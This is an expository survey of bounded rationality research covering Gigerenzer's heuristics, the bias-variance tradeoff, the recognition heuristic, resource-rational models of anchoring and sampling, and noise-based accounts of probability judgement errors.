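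### Risk, ambiguity and uncertainty

Decision problems differ in how much a person knows about them. Under risk, as in roulette, she knows every possible outcome and its probability. Under ambiguity, she knows the possible outcomes but not all the probabilities, as when she bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reserves the word "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody knows, or could know, all the possible future states and their consequences. A company that launches a new kind of product faces uncertainty in this sense, because its customers may find uses for it, or reasons to dislike it, that no one has imagined.

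Savage's theory can deal with ambiguity, because a person who does not know the probabilities can supply her own, though the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people instead avoid bets with unknown probabilities. But it cannot deal with uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense. The expected utility of an act is a sum over all possible states of the world, and nobody can include a state she has not thought of. Savage therefore limited his theory to small worlds, like Allais' lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, as opposed to large worlds, like starting a business. According to Gigerenzer, Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events can happen, or to problems like chess, where the rules are clear but nobody can compute the best move.

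Showing that simple rules work better in large worlds takes evidence beyond the limits of Savage's theory, and some of it comes from finance. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to find the best mix of investments from their expected returns and the way those returns vary together. An investor has to estimate these figures from past prices. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a study in which Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimising methods, including Markowitz's, with dividing the money equally. On seven investment problems, the optimising methods used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the following month. Equal division, which needs no data, came first out of 15 on one measure of returns, second on turnover and fifth on a measure of return relative to risk. None of the optimising methods consistently earned more.

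### Take-the-best

The heuristic that Gigerenzer's group has studied most closely is take-the-best, which he and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It is meant to describe how people judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, for instance which of two cities has more inhabitants. They rely on cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among all the pairs that it distinguishes. If the football cue has a validity of 0.87, then in 87% of pairs in which only one city has such a team, that city is the larger. The heuristic has three parts:

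1. Search rule: look at the cues in order of validity, beginning with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that one object has and the other lacks.
3. Decision rule: choose the object that has this cue.

If no cue distinguishes the two objects, the person guesses. Suppose she is judging which of two German cities is larger. Having hosted a major exposition is a very good sign of size, but she knows that neither city has done so. She next considers football and finds that only one city has a team in the top league. She chooses that city as the larger and stops, even if the other has an airport and a university.

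Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, uses all the cues and weights them so that their weighted sum fits the known cases as closely as possible. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with take-the-best on 20 data sets. One problem was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They used cross-validation, fitting each method to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on average about the new ones. It used only 2.4 cues per judgement, against 7.7 for regression. Counting the cues in favour of each object also beat regression. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and none expected it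 to win.

Regression may be too weak a benchmark. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and other machine-learning methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. However, Chater's team tested the methods on all the cities, including those they had learned from, which favours a method that is good at storing past cases. When the psychologist Henry Brighton repeated the comparison using only new cities for the test, take-the-best did best at every sample size. Brighton and Gigerenzer later compared it with six methods on 83 German cities, averaging over 5,000 random divisions of the data, and it did best at nearly every sample size.

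Gigerenzer's group ran many of these tests itself. In their sympathetic review *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) cite a broader study by Özgür Şimşek of 51 real data sets. She looked at when a rule that decides on one cue does as well as a weighted sum of cues. It does so when each cue outweighs all the later ones together (as with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4), when one object is better on every cue, or when one object is never behind as the cues are added up from the most important down. These conditions were very common. In the median data set, a one-cue rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases.

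### Why a biased rule can predict better

Şimşek's conditions explain how a person can ignore most of the evidence without losing accuracy, but not how ignoring it could make her more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton use a result from statistics to explain that.

Suppose a woman wants to predict how much she will enjoy her next meal at a restaurant, on a scale of 0 to 10. Her meals there would average 7 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 3, but she does not know this. One method is to take the average of the meals she has already had. This method has no bias, because its predictions are right on average. But after only four meals the prediction depends heavily on luck, and its variance is 9/4, or 2.25. Another method is to guess 6, the average for restaurants in her town, whatever her own meals were like. This guess is always 1 too low, but it has no variance. With either method,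 the next meal may happen to be unusually good or bad, and she cannot do anything about that. The three sources of error add up:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Irreducible noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of her four meals | 0 | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Always guess 6 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The biased method is better here because she has so little experience. After nine meals the two methods are equally good, and after that her own average is better. The result also depends on how accurate the fixed guess is. If the town average had been 4, it would have been worse than her own average from the second meal on. Kahneman's equation for errors of judgement has the same form, but what he calls noise corresponds to the variance here, not to the irreducible noise, which is in the world rather than in the judgement.

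Methods that can fit almost any pattern tend to have high variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it matched the 30 days, but the most flexible curves predicted the other days poorly because they followed accidental ups and downs in the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting. In a simulation where the true pattern was a cubic curve, a quadratic curve predicted better than a curve of degree ten, even though only the latter can reproduce a cubic.

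Take-the-best avoids some overfitting because it ranks each cue separately, ignoring how the cues overlap. A "greedy" version accounts for the overlap by recalculating each cue's validity on only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that the greedy version is better at fitting known cases. But when Brighton and Gigerenzer tested both versions on new cities, the original was more accurate. The greedy version estimates its later validities from fewer and fewer pairs, so they vary more from sample to sample.

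The original version is not always better. Brighton and Gigerenzer also built an artificial environment in which each cue outweighed all the later ones combined. Take-the-best should be ideal there, and it had no bias, but the greedy version predicted better because its variance was lower. In another artificial environment, where every cue was perfectly valid, take-the-best predicted better. These results limit what can be concluded from Şimşek's conditions, which guarantee that a one-cue rule loses nothing if the person already has the cues in the right order. She may have to learn that order from a few examples. A theorem also shows that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of prediction is better than any other.

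The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the equation, which adds bias and variance, holds only for squared error. When an answer is simply right or wrong, as in the city problem, the two combine by multiplication. This does not affect the tests of take-the-best, which count correct answers, but it makes the explanation of the rule's success less simple than the equation suggests.

Brighton and Gigerenzer think that researchers pay too much attention to bias and too little to variance, a habit they call the "bias bias". One of their examples is predicting which customers will buy again. Experienced managers use the simple rule that anyone who has bought nothing for a certain time, such as nine months, is no longer a customer. In a 2008 study, this rule correctly classified 83% of a clothing business's customers, while a sophisticated statistical model correctly classified 75%. For an airline,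 the figures were 77% and 74%, and for a music business, both methods scored 77%.

### The recognition heuristic

An even simpler rule uses ignorance. Under the rule that Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) describe in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, a person who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. The rule works where recognition is a good sign of that value. For example, newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so people are more likely to have heard of the large ones. The rule would be little help in judging which of two cities is further north.

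Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. So few people and a single pair of cities prove very little, but a formula shows how the result could hold more generally.

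Imagine a test that covers every pair from a list of N cities, taken by someone who recognises n of them. Let α be the recognition validity, her chance of being right if she chooses the recognised city when she recognises only one. Let β be the knowledge validity, her chance of being right when she recognises both and has to use what else she knows. When she recognises neither, she guesses. Her expected share of correct answers is

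f(n) = [α × n(N − n) + 1/2 × (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β × n(n − 1)/2] / [N(N − 1)/2]

Each term in the first bracket is the number of pairs of one kind, multiplied by her chance of getting such a pair right. The second bracket is the total number of pairs. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The middle sister recognises 50 of them, with a recognition validity of 0.8 and a knowledge validity of 0.6:

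| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises one city | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| She recognises neither | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| She recognises both | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 |

She gets about 68% right. Her older sister recognises all 100 cities, so she can never use the rule and gets 60% right. The youngest has heard of none of them and gets 50%. With these validities, anyone who recognises between 20 and 99 cities does better than the older sister.

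Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. They prove that it occurs whenever the recognition validity is higher than the knowledge validity, provided that neither changes with the number of cities a person recognises. The older sister's problem is that she can no longer tell which cities are obscure, not that she has learned too many facts. If she remembered which 50 names she had known before studying, she could still use the rule for those pairs and would get about 70% right.

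Pachur notes in *Recognition-based inference* that the proviso about constant validities is a weak point, because a person's recognition validity usually changes when she learns a new name. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore had a computer program learn the names of 83 German cities, starting with those that the most University of Chicago students had recognised. The validities could now vary, but the program's accuracy still rose and then fell as it learned more names. When it also learned two useful facts about each city it recognised, it did worse with all 83 cities than with only 23. The decline was slight when it learned nine facts about each city, which is perhaps more than any German knows.

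Studies of people have given mixed results. Smithson, in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, lists three that support the effect, one that found it to be small, and two in which people who knew less did about as well as people who knew more. In one of the last two, 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football correctly predicted 63% of the results in a round of the FA Cup, while 54 British students predicted 66%. The Turkish students did impressively well, but they did not do better than the British students, as the effect would require.

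### Do people judge this way?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nearly all the evidence on the accuracy of take-the-best comes from computer simulations. A rule's success in a simulation does not show that people use it. Stopping early saves time if people check cues one after another, but Chater and colleagues suggest that people may process many cues at once, in which case it would save little time.

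There is more direct evidence for the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 American students pairs of large German cities. When students recognised only one of the two, they chose it 90% of the time on average. But a student who has heard of Munich probably also knows something about it, and may choose it for that reason. *Recognizing Users of the Recognition Heuristic* raises this objection and proposes an index to separate people who rely on recognition alone from those who use further knowledge. In the experiments it covers, participants who knew more used what they knew. Smithson cites a related finding by Rüdiger Pohl, that people followed recognition more often when they knew something else about the object they recognised. If recognition alone decided their choices, further knowledge should have made no difference. A less-is-more effect would not settle the question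 either, because *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic*, by Beaman, Smith and colleagues, shows that it can also arise when people judge by limited knowledge.

In *Towards competitive instead of biased testing of heuristics*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011) reply that critics should not treat a poor result for the heuristic as a victory for an unspecified alternative. They cite a study in which Julian Marewski and colleagues specified five rival models that allow further knowledge to outweigh recognition. The recognition heuristic predicted people's answers better than any of them. In a review published the same year, Gigerenzer and Goldstein concluded that the heuristic consistently predicts the answers of a substantial proportion of people, even when other cues point the other way. This is weaker than their original claim, made in 2002, that whenever the rule applies, recognition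 alone determines the answer, whatever else a person knows.

### How the mind chooses a rule

Gigerenzer describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of specialised heuristics. No rule works everywhere, so people also need a way to pick the right one, which they seem to manage to some extent. According to *The Simple Life*, Thorsten Pachur and Ralph Hertwig found in 2006 that people relied on recognition much less often when it was a poor guide, though still more often than chance.

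Evolution may have determined which rule some animals use. Bennett Galef let rats smell a new food on their neighbours' breath. A week later he fed them this food and another new one, then made them ill. Afterwards they avoided the food they had not smelled on their neighbours. In a further experiment, rats accepted a food even if the neighbour that had eaten it was sick. Relying on recognition is sensible for a rat as long as other rats usually know what is safe to eat.

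People cannot have evolved to know how football teams relate to city size, so they have to learn the validity of such cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that descriptions of take-the-best leave out much of the work, because they begin with a person who already has all her cues in order. Gigerenzer's colleagues reply that ordering them takes less effort than critics suppose. Knowing when the heuristic will succeed is harder. Brighton and Gigerenzer admit that it is difficult to work out where a rule will have low variance, and they needed thousands of simulated trials to compare two versions of take-the-best. An ordinary person might learn from experience which rule works without understanding why, but only if she finds out whether her judgements were right.

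### Can every bias be defended?

In his 2018 paper, Gigerenzer used "bias bias" in another sense, to mean the tendency to see systematic errors where people make only random errors or none at all. He thinks this has happened with several famous biases.

One example is the belief that a coin is more likely to produce two heads and then a tail than three heads in a row. In exactly three tosses, the two are equally likely. But Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out that people usually see longer series. In four tosses, two heads followed by a tail appear somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible series, and three heads in a row appear in only 3. This is because runs of heads can overlap, so a series of four heads contains two runs of three. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing three heads and then a tail is about 75%, compared with about 50% for four heads in a row.

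This may explain the intuition, but it does not make people right about the six coin tosses described earlier, because that question was about exactly six tosses. The explanation also does not fit the example very well, because in a long series of tosses, the irregular pattern that people think more likely takes 66 tosses to appear on average, while three heads followed by three tails takes 64.

Gigerenzer has a better case with the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players at Cornell University take 100 shots each. For all but one of them, hits and misses were about equally common after three hits in a row, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. But chance alone would, on average, produce a smaller share of hits than misses after a streak.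 Suppose a player hits half his shots at random and takes four. Six of the 16 possible series include a shot that comes straight after two hits. All such shots are hits in two of these series, half are hits in one, and none are hits in the other three. The average share of hits across the six series is 2.5/6, or about 42%, so a player who hits 50% after a streak is beating chance. When Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found that a streak raised the players' success rate by 11 percentage points.

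Random error can also look like bias, because estimates that contain it regress toward the mean. In a 1978 study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, and many writers took this as evidence that people systematically misjudge risks. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and also analyzed the data starting from the estimates. Among the causes that people thought rare, the true numbers were mostly higher than the estimates, which seems to show the opposite bias.

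Gigerenzer also doubts that breaking the rules of logic does people much harm. He cites Hal Arkes and colleagues, who searched more than 100 studies of circular preferences and found none showing that anyone had become a money pump. He acknowledges that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none.

The ecological view does not excuse every bias. Gigerenzer accepts that people make errors and that the gambler's fallacy is one of them. Violating the conjunction rule is an even clearer error, since there is no environment in which a person is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone defending that answer can argue that judging by resemblance usually works, or that people misunderstood the question, but not that the answer would be correct in another environment.

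Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, apply this kind of distinction to medicine, where researchers have listed more than 100 biases. They think some are reliable in the right setting. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with all the typical signs of appendicitis will usually be right to judge by resemblance, and deciding quickly may save the patient's life. Other biases make judgements less accurate but are still useful, because a doctor or health official with little time must still act. A third group leads to mistakes without any practical benefit, and Amoretti and Lalumera want medical training to concentrate on those.

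## The view that errors follow from limited computation

Gigerenzer argues that people can use simple rules without giving up accuracy. Defenders of resource rationality accept that more thought would often improve an answer, but point out that thinking takes time and effort that could go to something else. A person who used both well would therefore still make some errors, and might make the same ones regularly.

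### Why no finite mind can be fully coherent

Suppose a person wants to assign a probability to every way several propositions could turn out together. Two propositions can be true or false in four combinations, three in eight, and n in 2ⁿ. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the rest, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to store. Ten propositions require 1,023 numbers, and 300 require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

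She would need only 300 numbers if she treated all the propositions as independent, but then she could infer nothing about one proposition from what she learned about another. A finite mind has to keep track of some connections and ignore the rest.

Coherence also requires what philosophers call logical omniscience. A coherent person is certain of every logical truth and believes everything that follows from her beliefs, however long the proof. Suppose someone accepts the rules of arithmetic and wonders whether 8,051 is prime. Those rules imply that it is not, because it equals 83 × 97, so coherence requires her to give it zero probability of being prime. If she has not yet found the factors, a sensible estimate would be about 20%, because roughly one in five odd numbers of that size is prime. That estimate is incoherent, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

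Even the consistency of a set of beliefs is hard to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. A full truth table for 140 propositions has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check them. The encyclopedia describes 2¹⁴⁰ as the number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. Checking pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. For example, any two of the three beliefs about the bakery described earlier can be true together, but all three cannot.

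Some ways of checking for inconsistencies are quicker than a truth table, but no known method is quick in every case. Computer scientists have similar results about Bayesian reasoning. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers people who know how a piece of evidence came about but have not been given its probabilities. An investor, for instance, may understand how a firm's finances, its managers' choices and its auditors' checks together produce an annual report. To apply Bayes' theorem, she needs to know how likely a healthy firm would be to publish exactly this report, and how likely a failing firm would be to do so.

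Liu proves that no efficient method can find the best action in every problem of this kind, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof relies on a standard but unproved assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty remains even with only two possible reports, because the evidence can make two actions almost equally good for the investor, so that a tiny difference in probability decides which is better.

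Settling for an approximate answer does not always help. If the method must do well after every possible report, no feasible method can guarantee the investor more than they could get by ignoring the reports. But Liu finds that if the number of possible reports is not too large, and the method may occasionally fail, the investor can imagine many firms and the reports they would produce, and act on the results.

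These theorems concern the hardest cases, and they apply to computers as much as to people. They show that nobody has a quick method that works on every problem, but a particular problem may still be easy. The disease problem needs only a few multiplications and a division, and the Linda problem needs no calculation at all. Intractability explains why people need shortcuts, but not why they use them on problems they could easily solve exactly.

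### When to stop thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, borrow an idea from research on artificial intelligence, where the best program for a computer is the one that performs best on that computer's actual hardware. They apply it to the brain. Among the procedures a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

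Thinking uses resources, including time and attention that the person could have given to something else. Working out the best procedure before each decision would itself take a great deal of computation, so Lieder and Griffiths think that people rely on good procedures that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced for most purposes. Because these processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people to fall short of the best use of their resources, and to need rules of thumb even for choosing a rule of thumb. That might be why people sometimes use a shortcut on an easy problem.

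One such procedure is satisficing, Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 is choosing among seven gambles. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five. One of them may be better, but reading them all takes time.

A more surprising case is deciding by mental samples. Suppose that one of two options will turn out right with a probability of 0.7, and the other with a probability of 0.3. A woman imagines how things might go, and her imagination matches these probabilities. If she imagines a single outcome and chooses accordingly, she picks the better option 70% of the time. Her chance of being right is

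0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority, she picks the better option with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Overall, she is right about 61% of the time (0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3). With a full calculation, she would always pick the better option and be right 70% of the time.

The first sample raises her success rate by 8 percentage points over a blind guess, but the next two add only 3 points between them. Suppose she faces a long series of such choices, each sample takes one second, and acting on a choice takes ten seconds:

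| Method | Chance of success | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 50% | 180 |
| One sample | 58% | 190 |
| Majority of three | 61% | 170 |
| Majority of five | 63% | 152 |

On these assumptions, the woman uses her time well by taking one sample, even though she is wrong 42% of the time. Full calculation would do better only if it took less than about 3.3 seconds. If acting took a minute instead of ten seconds, five samples would be slightly better than one or three.

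This may explain probability matching, a well-known experimental result. When one of two responses is correct on 70% of trials, many people choose it about 70% of the time instead of every time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that a person who took one sample per trial would do the same. They add that people choose the likelier response more often when the rewards are larger, as they would if larger rewards led them to take more samples. But the explanation is incomplete, because someone who has seen a hundred trials could decide to choose the likelier response every time, which would take less thought than sampling afresh on each trial.

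People sometimes take too long to decide. In experiments where they watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, they earn the most by balancing speed against accuracy. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than is optimal before they answer.

### Anchoring as unfinished adjustment

Lieder and his colleagues explain anchoring in a similar way. As *Pause before action* describes their model, a person starts from an initial number, the anchor, and repeatedly considers small random changes to it. She is more likely to accept a change if the new value seems more probable than the current one. After enough steps her estimate no longer depends on the anchor, but if she stops earlier, it is still too close to it.

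A simplified example shows why it can make sense to stop thinking early. Suppose that with unlimited thought a man would settle on an estimate of 40, that each step of thought closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and that he considers the effort of a step as bad as an error of 2 points. If he starts from 80, the first step brings him 8 points closer, the second 6.4 and the third about 5. The eighth would bring him less than 2 points closer, so he stops after seven, at about 48. If he starts from 0, he stops at about 32. If he considers the effort of a step as bad as an error of 4 points, he stops after four steps, at about 56 or 24.

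The model gives a reason for the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman described, and it implies that anchoring should be stronger when thinking is harder and weaker when accuracy matters more. The evidence for this is mixed:

- *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but its own study found that grogginess after waking at night did not strengthen anchoring.
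- *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard task, where the experimenter supplies the anchor.
- Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found that intelligence had little to do with anchoring overall, but that among more reflective people the more intelligent ones were substantially less prone to it. Teovanović takes this as evidence for insufficient adjustment.

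The model does not easily explain the effect of the wheel of fortune. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, and it is unclear why a mind that uses its resources well would start from a random number. The model better fits anchors that people produce themselves, such as a partial product in a long multiplication.

### Noise that produces bias

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people judge probabilities by the correct rules but with an unreliable memory. In their model, a person estimates how often it rains by counting the rainy days among those she remembers. Each time she checks a day, there is a small probability d that she misreads it, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true share of rainy days in her memory is p, she counts a share 1 − d of the rainy days and a share d of the dry ones. Her average estimate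 is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, she would on average estimate a true probability of 5% as 14%, and one of 95% as 86%. Only a probability of 50% would stay the same. When rain is rare, there are many more dry days to misread than rainy ones, so her errors raise the estimate. Random errors in reading memories therefore bias the final judgement, and averaging many judgements would not remove that bias.

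The formula fits several known errors. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which psychologists call conservatism. They also tend to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole. In the model, splitting an event into three exclusive parts adds 2d to the total, because each part gets its own d and the whole gets only one. Estimates for an event and its opposite are an exception, and should add up to 100% on average.

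Noise can also make a person break the conjunction rule. If "A and B" is nearly as probable as A, random variation will sometimes make the estimate for "A and B" higher than the estimate for A. This should happen most often when A is improbable and B is very probable, and studies have found that pattern. The error in the Linda problem almost vanished when people knew nothing about her, which fits this explanation because the description makes her likely to be a feminist.

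Costello and Watts tested their account with a combination of probabilities in which the noise should cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

because adding the rainy days to the windy days counts the days that are both twice, and so does adding the days that are both to the days that are either. In the model, the average estimates combine to

(1 − 2d) × [P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)] + d + d − d − d = 0

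so the result should be zero however noisy the person's memory is. In the first experiment, 83 people estimated how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland, for 12 pairs such as cloudy and cold. They broke the conjunction rule in 49% of cases. In 51%, they made the corresponding mistake with "or", judging "A or B" less probable than one of its parts. Yet the combination averaged 0.66 on a scale of 100 points.

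In a second experiment with 66 people, the average was −3.90. A different combination that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts stress that the two together average −0.01, but this is because two small deviations in opposite directions nearly cancel.

They overstate their case when they also argue that a heuristic could produce such a cancellation only by an unlikely coincidence. Suppose a man thinks A has a probability of 20% and B 80%, and judges "A and B" by a weighted average that counts the lower number three times as much as the higher. He gets 35%. If he reverses the weights for "A or B", he gets 65%. Both answers break the rules of probability, but 20 + 80 − 35 − 65 is zero.

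Costello and Watts have separate evidence against such averaging. People who averaged would break the conjunction rule on almost every pair. Random variation would sometimes hide the error, so noisier people should make it less often. In the second experiment, noisier people made it more often (a correlation of 0.57). However, Costello and Watts calculated noise partly from the same estimates of joint events that they used to count errors. Anyone who overrates joint events, for any reason, will therefore tend both to score as noisy and to break the rule. Asking people the same questions twice would measure noise more directly.

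The simple model also implies that people would break the conjunction rule at most half the time, but in the Linda problem they broke it much more often. Costello and Watts reply that experiments with better controls usually find rates of 50% or less. In later work they assumed that memory is noisier for joint events than for single ones. Suppose "bank teller" has a true probability of 5% and "feminist bank teller" 4%. If d is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the average estimates are 14% and 22.4%, so most people could get the order wrong.

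### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues explain the same pattern of estimates differently. They imagine someone at a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stand with a ball. She pictures one throw, and it succeeds. If she reported the share of successes in her sample, she would call success certain, which would be rash. She would do better to allow for her small sample by adding a number β to both the number of successes and the number of failures before working out the share. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

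This is what Bayes' theorem recommends if she starts with a suitable symmetrical belief about how likely such events tend to be. With N samples, her average estimate is

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

For eight samples and β = 1, this comes to 0.8p + 0.1, the same as in the noise model with d = 0.1. The two models agree whenever d = β/(N + 2β). In the noise model the person misreads her memories, while in the other model she reads them correctly and then makes a reasonable correction.

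The correction makes her probabilities incoherent. After that single imagined throw, she gives a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The correction does usually make her more accurate. If the true chance of success is 70%, her expected squared error after one sample is about 0.04, compared with 0.21 if she reported the raw share. For very rare events, however, it makes her less accurate. If the true chance is 1%, her expected squared error is about 0.11 with the correction and 0.01 without it. Whether the correction is rational therefore depends on how often people have to judge extreme probabilities.

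The models treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, differently. In the noise model a person can misread both the ice and the frost, while in the sampler she imagines only icy days. Zhu and colleagues compared the models in two experiments that used closely related weather descriptions such as "icy" and "frosty". The sampler predicted people's average answers better. Which model best fits the spread of individual answers depends on how many samples people are assumed to take.

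Both models could turn out to be wrong, because each implies that people's probability estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* discusses reports that the estimates sometimes do not, though it is not yet clear how general this is.

### Can any error be called optimal?

When a resource-rational model fails to match what people do, Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to revise their assumptions about which operations the mind performs and how much effort they take, then try again. This approach is open to the objection that any error can be made to look optimal by assuming that avoiding it takes too much effort. For example, researchers could explain why people neglect base rates by assuming that remembering them is hard, and explain why people rely on them too heavily by assuming that taking in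 new evidence is hard.

Two models published in 2026 show how much depends on these assumptions. In *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, Zhu and Griffiths conclude that people with little computing power available may not take full account of new data. A formula from the Gershman Lab expresses this as Bayes' theorem with less weight on the evidence. In the disease problem, a positive result should multiply the odds of illness by 20. If limited computation reduces that factor to its square root, the estimated probability of illness falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But the usual wrong answer is 95%, so the model needs another assumption to explain the best-known error about base rates.

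Kopp (2026), in *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty*, gives the base rate a weight between 0 and 1 and the evidence the remainder, so the weight can shift toward either. With no weight on the base rate, the answer to the disease problem is 95%, and with all the weight on it, the answer is 0.1%. Every answer in between corresponds to some weight, so fitting a weight after the fact explains very little. The theory also predicts that vivid evidence will gradually lose its extra influence in an informative environment but keep or increase it in a noisy one. This prediction can be tested, but Kopp presents no new data.

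The best reply to the charge is to measure limits separately from the errors they are supposed to explain. Some limits are well known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George Miller's finding that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the number nearer four. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows that it is at least possible to infer a memory limit from behaviour. A program tracked simulated agents as they looked for a goal in a maze, and it usually needed fewer than 100 steps to infer how quickly each one forgot. However, the program was given the kind of limit the agents had, which researchers cannot assume about people.

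Another way is to change how much effort thinking takes and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that people who give up quickly on a hard problem may have judged that more work would achieve little. They would be following the rule of continuing only while the expected gain outweighs the effort. But a person can misjudge the gain. The paper proposes giving AI models randomly chosen amounts of computation on the same problem to measure how much the extra work helps. Giving people randomly chosen amounts of time would test whether those who gave up were right to.

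The finding about moving dots shows that people can fall short even by this approach's standard. A defender might say that people take too long because they dislike mistakes more than the payments imply, but would need separate evidence for this.

Lieder and Griffiths call their approach a "methodological device" for building models, and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* goes further and argues that current Bayesian models cannot show that people are rational, because most assume that the mind only approximates the calculations Bayesian rationality requires.

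### "Ought implies can"

Nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder. Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that people likewise cannot be required to carry out reasoning that is beyond them. Thorstad adds that even when something is possible, the time and effort it takes matter. A person could walk from Oxford to London, but it may be irrational to do so when there is a train.

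Thorstad distinguishes two ways to understand this. On the weak reading, rationality can be assessed in two compatible ways, one that takes human limits into account and one that ignores them. On the strong reading, which Thorstad favours, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on those limits. Either way, a person may reach incoherent beliefs by the best method available to her. Some philosophers would call those beliefs rational. Others would say she reasoned well but her beliefs still break a norm, which matches the earlier distinction between judging an answer and judging the thinker.

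Defenders of the ideal compare it to a physicist's model that leaves out friction. They argue that although nobody can check all her beliefs for consistency, a reflective adult checks more of them than a young child does and seems more rational for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that physicists later put the friction back, while many philosophers treat their ideal as final. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, points out that people must choose between a heuristic and their own clumsy attempt at the ideal rule, and that the attempt is often less accurate.

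Karlan also asks whether doing one's best is an achievement or only an excuse. A host who cannot tell petrol from gin may do his best to serve a safe drink and still give his guest petrol. He has an excuse, but he has achieved nothing. Karlan thinks heuristics are different because they often lead to accurate conclusions, and an ideal adviser who knew a person's limits would recommend them.

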